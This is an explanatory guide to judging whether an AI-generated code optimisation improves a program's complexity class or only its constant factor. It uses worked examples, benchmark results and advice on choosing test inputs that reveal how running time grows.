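# How to tell whether an AI code optimisation improves the algorithm or only the constant factor

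## Growth rate and constant factors

When a large language model optimises a program, it rewrites the code to give the same results in less time or with less memory. If the new program is faster, its running time may grow more slowly as the input gets larger, or it may grow at the same rate while each step takes less time. A single test run usually can't distinguish the two, but a further run on an input a thousand times larger can. Anyone deciding whether the new program can handle next year's data needs to know which kind of improvement it is.

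*Multi-level Code Optimization via Mixture of Prompts* (2026) compares two optimisation tools that use language models on the same small program. EffiLearner, the older tool, ran the program on some test cases, identified two print statements as the slowest lines and optimised those. This reduced the running time to 57 milliseconds, 1.21 times as fast as the original. Optimo, the paper's own tool, first changed the algorithm so that its running time grew in proportion to m rather than m + n, where m and n describe the size of the input. It then also made reading the input faster. Its version took 29 milliseconds, 2.38 times as fast as the original.

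Optimo changed the algorithm and the constant factor at once, so nobody can tell from the figure 2.38 how much each change contributed. Going from m + n to m saves a lot only when n is large relative to m. If n never exceeds m, and a unit of each takes about the same time, dropping n can at most halve the work.

### O, Θ and the choice of input

The input size, n, is the quantity whose growth is under study: the length of a list, say, or the number of records in a file. A program may have several. Computer scientists describe how cost grows with n in a notation that Knuth (1976), in *Big Omicron and Big Omega and Big Theta*, put into its present form. A cost g(n) is O(f(n)) if there are positive constants C and n₀ such that

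|g(n)| ≤ C·f(n) for all n ≥ n₀.

It is Θ(f(n)) if there are positive constants C, C′ and n₀ such that

C·f(n) ≤ g(n) ≤ C′·f(n) for all n ≥ n₀.

Knuth reads O as "order at most" and Θ as "order exactly". For example, a program that needs 3n² + 50n + 200 steps is Θ(n²), because the count lies between 3n² and 4n² from n = 54 onwards. It is also O(n²) and O(n³), though the O(n³) bound is too loose to be much use.

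The difference matters when someone compares two programs. Knuth complained of people who reject a sorting method because its running time is O(n²), even though an upper limit cannot show that a method is slow. Similarly, if a model labels the old version of a program O(n²) and the optimised one O(n log n), both labels can be correct even if the old version already ran in n log n steps. A claim of improvement therefore needs Θ for both versions, though many people write O when they mean Θ. The form of f, such as n, n log n or n², is the program's complexity class.

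The amount of work also depends on which input of size n the program gets. The worst case is the most work that any input of that size can cause, and the average case is the mean over a stated distribution of inputs. *How Efficient Is LLM-Generated Code?* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of searching for a string of length m inside a string of length n by trying every position. On random text, most positions fail after a letter or two, and the search takes Θ(n + m) time. In the worst case (a long run of the letter a, and a pattern of many a's with a b at the end), nearly every position takes m comparisons, and the search takes Θ(nm) time. Replacing this search with a linear-time one therefore improves the growth rate in the worst case, but perhaps only the constant factor on random text.

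### What an edit can change

For most programs the running time on a given kind of input fits a simple model:

T(n) = a·f(n) + lower-order terms.

Here f(n) is the growth term, a is the constant factor, and the lower-order terms are those that become negligible relative to f(n) as n grows, such as the time to start up or read a configuration file. Lecture slides from Princeton University give an example with a measured running time of about 1.006 × 10⁻¹⁰ × n^2.999 seconds. The growth is roughly n³, and the constant is about a tenth of a nanosecond. A faster processor or a different language would change the constant but not the exponent.

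An edit can act on any of the three parts. Moving a set-up step out of the program reduces the lower-order terms. Swapping a slow library call for a fast one inside the main loop lowers *a*. Sorting a list once instead of comparing every pair of items changes *f*. *BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) separates *a* from *f*. The benchmark fits a complexity class to each program's measured times and uses the fitted coefficient only to rank programs within the same class.

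### How the speedup behaves as n grows

The speedup at size n is the old running time divided by the new one:

S(n) = T_old(n) / T_new(n).

Write the old time as a₁·f(n) + r₁(n) and the new time as a₂·g(n) + r₂(n), where r₁ and r₂ stand for the lower-order terms. If the edit left the growth term alone, then g = f, and dividing top and bottom by f(n) gives

S(n) = (a₁ + r₁(n)/f(n)) / (a₂ + r₂(n)/f(n)).

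Both fractions inside the brackets go to zero, so S(n) tends to the constant a₁/a₂, and the gain is a constant factor. If the edit changed only the lower-order terms, a₁ equals a₂ and the speedup tends to 1. For example, a program that goes from 2n + 1,000 steps to 2n + 100 is 8.5 times as fast at n = 10, but less than 0.1% faster at n = 1,000,000.

Now suppose the new growth term really is smaller. OpenDSA's *Growth Rates Review* defines two functions as having different growth rates when their ratio goes to infinity or to zero, and here f(n)/g(n) goes to infinity. Dividing the top by f(n) and the bottom by g(n) gives

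S(n) = (f(n)/g(n)) × (a₁ + r₁(n)/f(n)) / (a₂ + r₂(n)/g(n)).

The factor after the multiplication sign again approaches a₁/a₂, but f(n)/g(n) grows without bound, so S(n) does too. This is an asymptotic gain, though the growth can be slow. If an edit takes a program from n log n to n, the speedup grows like log n, which only doubles between a thousand items and a million.

A speedup at one size is weak evidence about the kind of gain. If a program takes n² steps, one rewrite might take n²/10 steps and another 100n. At n = 1,000 the original takes a million steps and each rewrite takes a hundred thousand, so a benchmark at that size would show a tenfold speedup for both. At n = 100,000 the n²/10 version is still 10 times as fast as the original, but the 100n version is 1,000 times as fast. At n = 10 the 100n version takes ten times as many steps as the original. The original and the 100n version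 break even at n = 100, their crossover size. A larger speedup at one size is no better evidence, because a big enough cut in the constant factor can produce any ratio.

Real patches show both patterns, sometimes together. *SWE-Opt* (2026), a benchmark of performance work on whole code repositories, plots the gains from one pull request against input size. The runtime gain climbs with size to around 100, while the gain in peak memory stays near 16. The change therefore appears to improve the growth rate of runtime but only the constant factor of memory use. A plot over a finite range cannot prove either, because a curve still rising at the largest input tested may flatten beyond it, but the plot is far more informative than any single point.

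### Four ways to compute a Fibonacci number

The Fibonacci numbers begin 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, and each one after the first two is the sum of the two before it. Computing the n-th number, F(n), is a problem in ENAMEL, the benchmark of Qiu and colleagues. It is a useful example here because its well-known solutions fall into three complexity classes, and two of the solutions are in the same class. The counts below are of arithmetic operations, not seconds.

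The naive program follows the definition directly. It computes F(n) by calling itself for F(n−1) and F(n−2), so it works out the same values over and over, and it performs F(n+1) − 1 additions. Nayuki's *Fast Fibonacci algorithms* describes the work as proportional to the answer itself, which grows exponentially, by a factor of about 1.618 each time n goes up by one. A loop that keeps the last two values and adds them needs n − 1 additions.

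Repeated doubling skips most of the sequence. Given F(k) and F(k+1), two identities jump straight to twice the index:

F(2k) = F(k)·[2F(k+1) − F(k)]

F(2k+1) = F(k+1)² + F(k)².

To reach F(80), the program passes through the indices 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80, with an extra addition wherever it must increase the index by one. It does one round of three multiplications for each binary digit of n, so the number of rounds is Θ(log n).

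The matrix method is also logarithmic. It raises the 2×2 matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0) to a power by repeated squaring, and the entries of the result are Fibonacci numbers. Dasdan (2018), in *Twelve Simple Algorithms to Compute Fibonacci Numbers*, counts eight multiplications in each product of two 2×2 matrices. According to Nayuki, doubling is the matrix method without its redundant calculations and is faster only by a constant factor.

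| n | Naive recursion (additions) | Loop (additions) | Matrix method (multiplications) | Doubling (multiplications) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88 | 9 | 32 | 12 |
| 20 | 10,945 | 19 | 40 | 15 |
| 40 | 165,580,140 | 39 | 48 | 18 |
| 80 | about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 79 | 56 | 21 |
| 10,240 | a number with 2,140 digits | 10,239 | 112 | 42 |

Replacing the matrix method with doubling gives a speedup of 8/3, or about 2.7, on every row. Replacing the loop with doubling gives speedups of 0.75, 1.3, 2.2, 3.8 and then 244, counting each addition or multiplication as one step and ignoring the few additions in the doubling method. The 0.75 means that the loop takes fewer steps at n = 10. Replacing naive recursion with the loop gives a speedup of about 10 at first and over four million by n = 40.

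The steady 8/3 depends on a refinement in Dasdan's code, which handles each binary digit 1 in the exponent with two additions. A plainer version uses another full matrix product for each 1, which takes eight more multiplications. Its ratio to doubling then varies between 2.7 and 5.3 with the digits of the exponent, without converging. This is still a constant-factor gain, because membership of the same Θ class guarantees only that S(n) stays between two fixed bounds. Guaranteeing a limit requires the stricter model with a single constant a.

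Counting arithmetic operations treats each one as a single step, however long the numbers are, but F(n) has about 0.7n binary digits. Dasdan therefore also gives the costs in operations on single bits. With schoolbook multiplication, the loop and the two logarithmic methods all take O(n²) bit operations, so doubling is asymptotically better than the loop only in arithmetic operations. With faster multiplication, it is asymptotically better in bit operations too. Anyone who claims a better complexity class should say which operations they are counting.

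### The size of an edit and the kind of gain

People who review optimised code often sort changes by appearance into local rewrites, which alter a few statements and keep the method of solution, and restructurings, which reorganise the program. Local rewrites often give constant-factor gains and restructurings often give asymptotic ones, but there are exceptions, so a reviewer can't reliably infer the kind of gain from the kind of edit, or the reverse.

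A short edit can change a program's growth rate, so a reviewer who judges by the length of the edit could mistake a better algorithm for a minor tweak. In the naive Fibonacci program in Python, for example, adding one line above the function tells the interpreter to store each result and look it up when the same call comes again. The recursion and the formula stay the same, but the running time falls from exponential to linear. Dasdan notes that with stored results the program makes at most n additions.

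Large edits that don't change the class are common in numerical code. *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025) tests COMPILOT, a system in which a language model proposes ways to reorganise nested loops. It can split them into blocks that fit the processor's fast memory (tiling), write out several passes of a loop in a row (unrolling), or share the passes among processor threads. The new code may look nothing like the original, but it does the same arithmetic in a different order. On the largest version of one benchmark, which computes correlations, the median speedup was 339 on a machine with 48 threads. A fixed number of threads can only divide the work by a fixed number, and tiling and unrolling reduce the time each step takes, so all three techniques change only the constant a. The paper also finds that larger inputs often allow higher speedups, so S(n) can rise for a while even when the class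 stays the same.

Two of Dasdan's programs compute F(n) with the same recursive formula, one by recursion and the other by a loop with a queue of indices and a hash table. The loop version is much longer, but both take O(log n) arithmetic operations. The rewrite does reduce memory, from O(n) stored cells to O(log n), because the recursive version allocates an array with a cell for every index up to n and fills only a few.

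A bigger edit also doesn't reliably produce a bigger constant-factor speedup. *Do AI Models Dream of Faster Code?* (2025) compares patches by language models with patches by the original developers in open-source Java projects. In Netty, a networking library, a developer made one benchmark 1.21 times as fast by having a queue hand out its newest item first instead of its oldest, which made better use of the processor's cache. A patch by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, targeted thread synchronisation instead and rewrote the heavily used method to address it. In the worst case, the patched code ran at about a third of the original speed.

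## Reading the edit before running it

A reviewer can often predict from the code alone which kind of gain an edit should give. The prediction should be specific enough for a timing run to refute it, such as "from Θ(n²) to Θ(n) in the number of orders" rather than "this is more efficient".

Suppose a shop keeps a list of orders and a list of blocked customers, and wants to find the orders from blocked customers. A language model replaces the first version of the code below with the second.

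```python
# before
flagged = []
for order in orders:
    if order.customer in blocked:      # blocked is a list
        flagged.append(order)

# after
blocked_set = set(blocked)
flagged = [order for order in orders if order.customer in blocked_set]
```

The reading takes four steps.

1. Name every quantity that can grow. Here n is the number of orders and b is the number of blocked customers.
2. For each line of both versions, write down what it costs and how often it runs. In the old version the loop makes n passes, and each `in` test compares the customer with up to b entries. In the new version, building the set takes b steps. Each of the n lookups then takes a constant number of steps on average, because a set uses a number computed from the item (its hash) to go almost straight to the right place.
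3. Multiply each cost by the number of times the line runs, add up the lines and keep the largest terms. This gives n × b for the old version and n + b for the new one.
4. State the change with its variables and the kind of input: "from Θ(nb) to Θ(n + b), when few orders come from blocked customers".

With 100,000 orders and 1,000 blocked customers, the old version makes about 100 million comparisons and the new one takes about 101,000 steps. Each time both lists double, the old version does four times as much work and the new one does twice as much, so the speedup keeps rising. If only the orders grow and the block list stays at 1,000, the work in both versions grows linearly with the number of orders and the speedup levels off. The edit is therefore an asymptotic gain if a shop's block list grows with its business, and otherwise a constant-factor gain.

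### Mistakes in counting

A reviewer can't always tell from the code which quantities can grow. Baik, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *CodeComplex*, labelled each of 9,800 competition programs in Java and Python with one of seven complexity classes. They included the running time of library calls, treated fixed quantities as constants and measured growth against the largest input variable. One of their examples splits a line of text into pieces and loops over them. It runs in constant time because the problem statement guarantees exactly three pieces, although the code alone looks linear. In ordinary software, such a limit may be in a configuration file or a contract, and the reviewer has to ask for it.

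The rule about the largest variable works for a dataset that needs one label per program, but it's too coarse for judging an edit because it would hide the difference between the two shops above.

Multiplying the iteration counts of nested loops can also overstate the running time. For example, a program might slide a window along a list of n items, with an outer loop that moves the right end one place per pass and an inner loop that moves the left end forward when necessary. Multiplying the counts gives n² steps, but the left end never moves back, so it makes at most n moves in the whole run and the program is Θ(n). O(n²) would be a true bound, but too loose to compare with a rewrite's O(n).

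A reviewer can't count the passes of some loops by reading the code, because the number depends on values that the program computes as it runs. *Learning based Methods for Code Runtime Complexity Prediction* (2019) notes that no universal function can compute the time complexity of every program. When a reviewer can't bound a loop, its entry should stay "unknown" until the code is timed.

### Edits that leave the class unchanged

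Many optimisations make each pass through a loop cheaper without changing the number of passes.

```python
# before
for x in values:
    print(math.sqrt(x))

# after
root = math.sqrt
print("".join([f"{root(x)}\n" for x in values]), end="")
```

The new version looks up `math.sqrt` once instead of n times, builds its lines in a list comprehension (Python's compact form of a loop) and calls `print` once. It still computes n square roots and writes n lines, so both versions are Θ(n). Moving the loop into compiled code, for instance by using the numerical library NumPy, can give a much larger speedup, but the compiled loop still processes n items.

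Moving work out of a loop, which programmers call hoisting, is a constant-factor change only if the work takes constant time. Suppose the loop also tested `x in set(allowed)`, where `allowed` is a list of length a. Python would rebuild the set on every pass, so moving `set(allowed)` above the loop would take the program from Θ(na) to Θ(n + a), even though the edit looks like hoisting `math.sqrt`.

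Compiler flags almost always change only the constant factor, but there are exceptions. With optimisation switched on, the C compiler Clang can substitute a formula for a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to n.

### Edits that can change the class

Gong, Voskanyan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models for Code Optimization*, a survey of the field, illustrate optimisation with the same replacement in Python. The loop takes O(n) steps, and the formula n(n + 1)/2 takes O(1). Few edits are that drastic. More often, an edit removes work that the program was repeating, as in this calculation of the average of the first i readings for every i:

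```python
# before
means = [sum(r[:i]) / i for i in range(1, len(r) + 1)]

# after
means, total = [], 0
for i, x in enumerate(r, 1):
    total += x
    means.append(total / i)
```

The old version adds up each group of readings from scratch, which takes 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 additions. The new version keeps a running total and makes n additions. For 1,000 readings, that's 500,500 additions compared with 1,000.

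Sorting can have a similar effect. Finding duplicates in a list by comparing every pair takes Θ(n²) steps in the worst case. Sorting the list first puts equal items next to each other, so one scan finds them, and the total is Θ(n log n) with a standard sorting method. But a program that sorts the list again on every pass of a loop may be slower than the one it replaced.

Storing the results of subproblems helps when the same subproblem comes up again, as it does in the naive Fibonacci program. If every call has different arguments, the program does all the old work and also uses time and memory to store the results. A cache of past requests likewise helps only if requests repeat. Replacing a list with a hash set improves the algorithm's complexity only if the list can grow. For a list of the seven weekdays, the gain is a constant factor at best.

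### Costs inside library calls

A one-line call may contain its own loop, so the reviewer needs to know how the library stores its data.

```python
# before
while queue:                     # queue is a list
    handle(queue.pop(0))

# after
queue = deque(queue)
while queue:
    handle(queue.popleft())
```

A Python list keeps its items side by side in memory. When `pop(0)` removes the first item, every remaining item moves up one place, so emptying a list of n items this way takes n(n − 1)/2 moves. Removing the first item from a `deque`, or double-ended queue, takes constant time. If `handle` takes constant time and adds nothing to the queue, the edit goes from Θ(n²) to Θ(n). If the old code had called `pop()`, which removes the last item, it would already have been linear, and changing to a deque could have saved only a constant factor.

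| Operation in a loop of n passes | What one call does | Total | Usual replacement | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `x in items`, with a list of n items | compares x with up to n items | Θ(n²) | a set | Θ(n) on average |
| `text = text + piece`, with short pieces | may copy all the text so far | up to Θ(n²) | `"".join(pieces)` | Θ(n) |
| `rest = rest[1:]`, with a list | copies all the remaining items | Θ(n²) | an index that moves forward | Θ(n) |
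| `items.pop(0)` | moves all the remaining items | Θ(n²) | `deque.popleft()` | Θ(n) |

The row on text may not apply in CPython, the standard Python interpreter, which can often extend a string in place when nothing else in the program refers to it. The old program may then already be linear, in which case `join` improves only the constant factor. Copying a block of memory is very fast per item, so the quadratic running time of repeated `pop(0)` calls or slices may not be noticeable until the list is long.

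### The EffiLearner and Optimo edits

The same method works for the small program that EffiLearner and Optimo each optimised. EffiLearner moved two print statements out of a loop. Assuming the program still prints the same text, this edit buffers the output, so a reader would predict a constant-factor gain. The measured speedup was 1.21.

*Multi-level Code Optimization via Mixture of Prompts* reports four edits that Optimo made in sequence. The first changed the complexity from O(m + n) to O(m). The next three replaced a `for` loop with a list comprehension, replaced the comprehension with Python's `map` function, and swapped the `input` calls for faster `readline` calls. Those three can change only the constant factor, so any asymptotic gain must come from the first.

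The combined speedup of 2.38 is good evidence that the edits cut the running time on the tested input, from about 69 milliseconds to 29, but poor evidence for the change of complexity class, because the first edit's share of the speedup depends on how large n was relative to m. Start-up time also distorts the figure. If the interpreter took a hypothetical 15 milliseconds to start in each run, the remaining work fell from 54 milliseconds to 14, a speedup of 3.9.

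The claim is easy to test by keeping m fixed and increasing n. If it is right, the old program's time should rise in a straight line and the new program's time should stay flat. But O(m) can't describe the whole program if n counts items in the input and the new program still reads them all, because the reading alone takes time proportional to n. O(m) could still be right if n is a number that the old code used as a loop limit, or if the new code skips part of the input.

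At each level, Optimo keeps a candidate that passes its correctness tests and beats the original on large test cases. A rewrite that only lowers the constant factor can pass both checks, even at the algorithm level. The paper reports that without that level, the overall speedup falls from 3.97 to 2.66 on the single functions in COFFE, a benchmark of code efficiency, and from 1.33 to 1.25 on its complete programs. So the algorithm-level prompts do contribute, especially on functions, but speedups on a fixed set of tests don't show how many programs moved to a lower complexity class.

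Optimo's method of finding bottlenecks is useful to a human reviewer too. Optimo runs the program on small and large inputs and looks for slow lines whose share of the running time increases, whereas EffiLearner picked the slowest lines. In this program, that led Optimo to the `for` loop. It then distinguishes two causes. If the line runs more often on the large input, the reviewer should examine the loop around it. If each execution takes longer, the line probably contains a hidden operation that takes longer on larger inputs, such as a list search or a slice.

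### How well models state the cost of code

A model that optimises a program will usually state the old and new complexity if asked. In *CodeWalk*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how often models get complexity right without running the code. They took Python programs from Baik and colleagues' dataset and chained them so that the output of one program became an input of the next. The models had to assign the whole chain to one of seven complexity classes, with no tools and with instructions to return only the label. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each chain length, based on 80 tasks per length.

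| Model | 1 program | 2 programs | 3 programs | 10 programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 68.8 | 65.0 | 57.5 | 35.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 63.8 | 60.0 | 48.8 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

With 80 tasks, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the differences between the two stronger models mean little. The collapse of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, comes almost entirely from running out of its budget before answering. For the stronger models, Fang and colleagues attribute the decline to the sizes of intermediate results. If one stage turns n items into n² items, a later stage that sorts them takes n² log n steps instead of n log n, so one mistake about an output size makes the step count wrong for every later stage.

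The chains are probably harder than typical code, because Fang and colleagues discarded every chain whose class was just that of its slowest part. Some of the reference answers are also debatable. One example program scans a grid of n rows and m columns, stores the distinct row patterns and compares them in pairs. The reference answer is "quadratic", and the prompt specifies n as the input size. But if m has a fixed limit, there are at most 2^m patterns, so the number of pairs stops growing and the program is linear in n. A model could also be marked wrong on a program like the one with three strings, where the code alone doesn't contain the answer. The true error rate on single programs may therefore be lower than 31%, but working out how much lower would require checking the labels.

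Operations that don't appear in the source code mislead models as well as people. In *Counting Without Running*, Bolet, Georgakoudis and colleagues (2025) asked three OpenAI models to predict how many floating-point operations 577 GPU programs would perform. The study tested exact counts at one input size, not how the counts grow. On the 204 programs whose counts follow directly from the source code, gpt-5-mini always identified the right type of arithmetic (single precision, double precision or neither), and its counts were nearly exact. On programs that mix the two precisions, the reasoning models' single-precision counts were off by a factor of about three million on average. On Nvidia hardware, a double-precision division also performs some single-precision operations that the source doesn't show, and the models gave the single-precision count as zero. A model that overlooked the work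 inside `pop(0)` in the same way would put a program in the wrong complexity class.

Unchecked statements of complexity are even weaker evidence. In *Analyzing Prominent LLMs*, Guimaraes, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) had four assistants solve 150 programming problems and give the Big O of each solution, then ranked the assistants by the complexities they reported. That ranking can't distinguish a model that writes efficient code from one that understates its code's complexity.

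A strong model's label for a single short function is right often enough to be worth testing, but it shouldn't be accepted untested. Checking a claimed improvement requires correct labels for both the old and new versions. If GPT-5.6-Sol's errors on the two versions were independent, both labels would be right only about 47% of the time. The errors probably aren't independent, since the versions share code, but there is still a real risk that at least one label is wrong. Baik and colleagues' scoring gives 6/7 of a point for calling an n log n program linear, but that mistake would hide an improvement from n log n to n.

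A model's claim is a usable hypothesis if it includes the size variables, the time complexity of each loop and library call in both versions, and a prediction of how the speedup will change as a named variable grows. If the claim is only "O(n²) to O(n)", the reader should ask the model for those details. Hahn, Lim and Han (2025) argue in *MEC$^3$O* that different models are better at different complexity classes, so a second model can help find weak points in the claim. Even if the two models agree, the speedup still needs to be measured, because both may have missed the time taken by the same library call.

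*SwiftSolve* (2025), a system that writes and improves competition programs, estimates a program's time complexity from how its running time grows with input size. It consults a language model only when the measurements are ambiguous, for example because the input sizes span less than a factor of ten. The measured classes are coarse enough that O(n) and O(n log n) programs usually both come out as O(n), so someone still has to look for the sort in the code to tell them apart.

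## Choosing inputs that show how cost grows

A prediction such as "from Θ(nb) to Θ(n + b)" can only be tested on inputs that make the growth visible. A program's existing tests often don't, because developers write most of them to check correctness and keep the inputs small. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a correctness test that runs a Fibonacci program only at n = 3, where replacing recursion with a loop gains almost nothing.

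Start-up time can also hide the growth. Suppose both versions of a program take 20 milliseconds to start. After that, the old version takes 10n² nanoseconds and the new one takes 100n nanoseconds.

| n | Old version | New version | Measured speedup | Speedup without start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1 ms | 20.01 ms | 1.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 30 ms | 20.1 ms | 1.5 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1.02 s | 21 ms | 49 | 1,000 |
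| 100,000 | 100 s | 30 ms | 3,334 | 10,000 |

Someone who stopped at n = 100 would conclude that the edit did nothing.

### Random inputs

Large random inputs can also mislead, as with the brute-force substring search described earlier. On random strings over 26 letters, the search makes about 1.04 comparisons at each place where the pattern could start. A pattern of m = 100 letters can start in 9,901 places in a text of n = 10,000 letters, so the search takes about 10,300 comparisons.

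If the text is 10,000 a's and the pattern is 99 a's followed by a b, the search makes 100 comparisons at every position, or 990,100 in all.

The Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, which never moves backwards in the text, needs at most about 2(n + m) comparisons on any input, or 20,200 here. Replacing brute force with it gives a speedup of at least 49 on the run of a's and no gain on the random strings. Qiu and colleagues examined two earlier benchmarks that used test generators written by GPT models. The inputs were mostly random, so those benchmarks couldn't distinguish the two kinds of search.

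### The range and spacing of sizes

The input sizes should span at least two powers of ten, and three if time allows. A reasonable smallest size is one at which the program takes about ten times as long as it does on an empty input. In the table above, the old version reaches that point at about n = 4,200, but the new version doesn't reach it until n is about 1.8 million, where the old one would take nine hours. So the two versions may need ranges that only partly overlap. Alternatively, the timer can start inside the program, after start-up.

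The old version's running time usually limits how large the test inputs can be. A quadratic program that takes 10 milliseconds at the smallest size takes 100 seconds at a hundred times that size and nearly three hours at a thousand times. A cubic program takes a million times as long when the input is a hundred times larger. The new version is worth running alone at sizes the old one can't manage, since a growth term that was too small to notice may show up there.

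Some complexity classes need a wider range of input sizes than others. A linear program and an n log n program still look much alike over a hundredfold range. Exponential programs need only a narrow range. The naive Fibonacci program takes about 11 times as long each time n increases by five, so sizes of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 are enough.

For other programs, each size should be a fixed multiple of the one before. Doubling from 1,000 to 128,000 takes eight sizes. Going up to 100,000 in equal steps of 1,000 takes a hundred sizes, and ninety of them are above 10,000, so few cover the lower part of the range. Starting from 1,000 instead of 1,024 also avoids powers of two, at which some data structures enlarge their storage. Both versions should get the same inputs. If the inputs are random, both versions should be run on several at each size.

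### Growing one quantity or several

When a program's input has more than one size, the size you increase can determine whether an optimisation appears to improve the algorithm or only the constant factor. The table below continues the example of searching for a's followed by a b. The figures for the new version are upper limits, calculated as 2(n + m).

| Change | n | m | Old version (comparisons) | New version (at most) | Speedup (at least) |
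|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 100 | 990,100 | 20,200 | 49 |
| Double the text | 20,000 | 100 | 1,990,100 | 40,200 | 50 |
| Double the pattern | 10,000 | 200 | 1,960,200 | 20,400 | 96 |
| Double both | 20,000 | 200 | 3,960,200 | 40,400 | 98 |

If only the text grows, the speedup stays at about 50, much as it levelled off for the shop with a fixed block list. If the pattern grows too, the speedup doubles.

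Lengthening the pattern alone works only up to a point. If the text stays at 10,000 letters, a pattern of 9,900 can start in 101 places, so the old version makes 999,900 comparisons, about as many as it made for a pattern of 100.

It is safest to grow each quantity separately, to see how running time depends on it, and then to grow them together in the proportion expected in use. Some quantities can't stay fixed while others grow. For example, in a network where every point is linked to every other, doubling the points roughly quadruples the links, so a program that does constant work per link will look quadratic in the number of points. Properties of the data can matter as much as its size, so *SWE-Opt* varies the data's characteristics and the properties of the functions under test as well as the input's size.

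### Worst cases for the old and the new version

The new version may run quickly on the input that makes the old version slowest. Quicksort, for example, picks one item of a list as the pivot, splits the other items into those smaller and those larger, and sorts each group the same way. It is fast when the groups are similar in size and slow when nearly all the items are in one group.

A sorted list is a worst case for a quicksort that always takes the first item as the pivot, as *SlowFuzz* (Petsios, Keromytis and colleagues, 2017) explains. *Singularity* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses a version that takes the middle item. That version's worst case is a list such as [4, 2, 0, 1, 3], where the smallest remaining item is in the middle at every split.

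Suppose a language model speeds up the first program by changing its pivot from the first item to the middle one. The table shows how many times each version compares an item with a pivot when sorting 1,023 different numbers.

| Input | First-item pivot (old) | Middle-item pivot (new) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted list | 523,775 | 8,705 | 60 |
| Random order | about 12,000 | about 12,000 | 1 |
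| Smallest item always in the middle | 262,655 | 523,775 | 0.5 |

On sorted lists the old version is quadratic and the new one takes n log n steps, so the speedup keeps rising with n. On random lists there's no difference. On the third kind of list both versions are quadratic, and the new one does twice the work. A tester who used only sorted lists, a worst case for the old version, would report an improvement from Θ(n²) to Θ(n log n), although both versions are Θ(n²) in the worst case. The edit may still be worthwhile, because sorted and nearly sorted lists are common.

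A tester should therefore build slow inputs for each version and run both versions on both sets. To support a claim about the worst case, the tester should compare each version's time on its own slowest inputs.

### Slow inputs by hand and by fuzzer

For a short program, the quickest way to find a slow input is to work out what would keep each loop running. In the shop example from the previous section, orders from customers who aren't on the block list do this, because each `in` test then goes through the whole list. A program that compares each item with the earlier ones and stops at the first duplicate runs longest on a list with no duplicates. Random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 would be a poor choice for that program, since it would stop after about 40 items on average, however long the list.

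Larger programs have too many loops for this, but a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on many slightly altered inputs, can search for slow inputs instead. SlowFuzz, by Petsios and colleagues, changes an input at random, counts the executed instructions and keeps the altered input if the count goes up. In their illustration with first-item quicksort, the list [8, 5, 3, 7, 9] makes the program execute 37 lines of code. Changing the 8 to a 1 raises that to 52, so SlowFuzz keeps the new list and continues from there until it reaches a sorted list. On real 64-byte inputs, SlowFuzz reached about 84% of quicksort's theoretical worst case after a million rounds, with no information about how the algorithm works. The slowest of a million random inputs fell well short of that.

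A search that accepts only increases in total work can get stuck. PerfFuzz (Lemieux, Padhye and colleagues, 2018) counts how often the program takes each step from one block of code to the next. It keeps any input that sets a record for one of these steps, even if the total work falls. In six-hour runs on four C libraries, with inputs of at most 500 bytes, its inputs produced execution paths 1.9 to 24.7 times as long as SlowFuzz's.

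A poor search for slow inputs can make a program appear to be in a lower complexity class than it is. Lemieux and colleagues also ran both tools on a program that checks web addresses against a pattern, with inputs of 10 to 60 bytes. PerfFuzz's inputs showed quadratic growth, while SlowFuzz's missed the worst case and showed growth only slightly faster than linear. A flat curve from a fuzzer is therefore weak evidence that a program scales well. It is weaker still for programs that accept only structured inputs, such as source code, because random changes mostly produce invalid ones. In *SAFFRON*, Le, Pasareanu and colleagues make this point about fuzzers in general.

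These tools also produce single inputs of a few dozen or a few hundred bytes, but measuring growth requires a series of inputs of different sizes. The tester can look for the pattern in a slow input and write a short program that produces it at any size. Wei and colleagues automate that step with a tool called Singularity, which searches for the generating program by mutating and combining small programs and favouring those whose outputs make the target run longest. For middle-item quicksort, the generator starts with [0] and repeatedly adds a larger number at each end. The tester can then time the sort on worst-case inputs of different lengths and fit a curve to the results.

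### Inputs written by language models

A language model can write such a generator directly. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) built the EvalPerf benchmark this way in *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation*. The model gets a problem with a correct solution, and a worked example of analysing the solution's complexity and asking what kind of input would exercise it. It then writes a function that takes a scale factor and returns an input, and a larger factor should give a more demanding input.

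The worked example is a test for prime numbers that tries possible divisors in turn up to about the square root of the number. Half of all whole numbers are even, and the program rejects those after one division, so large random numbers are usually quick to test. The generator returns the largest prime below the scale factor instead of a random number. For a prime near a trillion, the program tries about a million divisors.

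EvalPerf then doubles the scale factor until some correct solution takes 20 seconds or 16 gigabytes of memory. To see whether this helped, Liu and colleagues counted the tasks whose solutions fell into at least four distinct groups by instruction count. They found 25 such tasks with the most demanding inputs from EvalPlus, an existing test collection, and 121 with the new generators.

EvalPerf scores programs on the largest input only, which separates fast programs from slow ones but doesn't show how they scale with input size. Its input generators could also produce the whole series of sizes, provided the scale factor has a known relation to input size. If a generator builds a square grid with `scale` cells on each side, doubling `scale` quadruples the number of cells, so a program that is linear in the number of cells will look quadratic in `scale`. *ShadowProbe* (2026), a system that looks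 for hidden complexity problems in code, guards against this by requiring the size of the generated input to grow as Θ(n), and sends generators that break the rule back for repair. It also prompts the model for several strategies per function, because any single generator may miss the worst case. BigO(Bench) instead enlarges existing inputs automatically.

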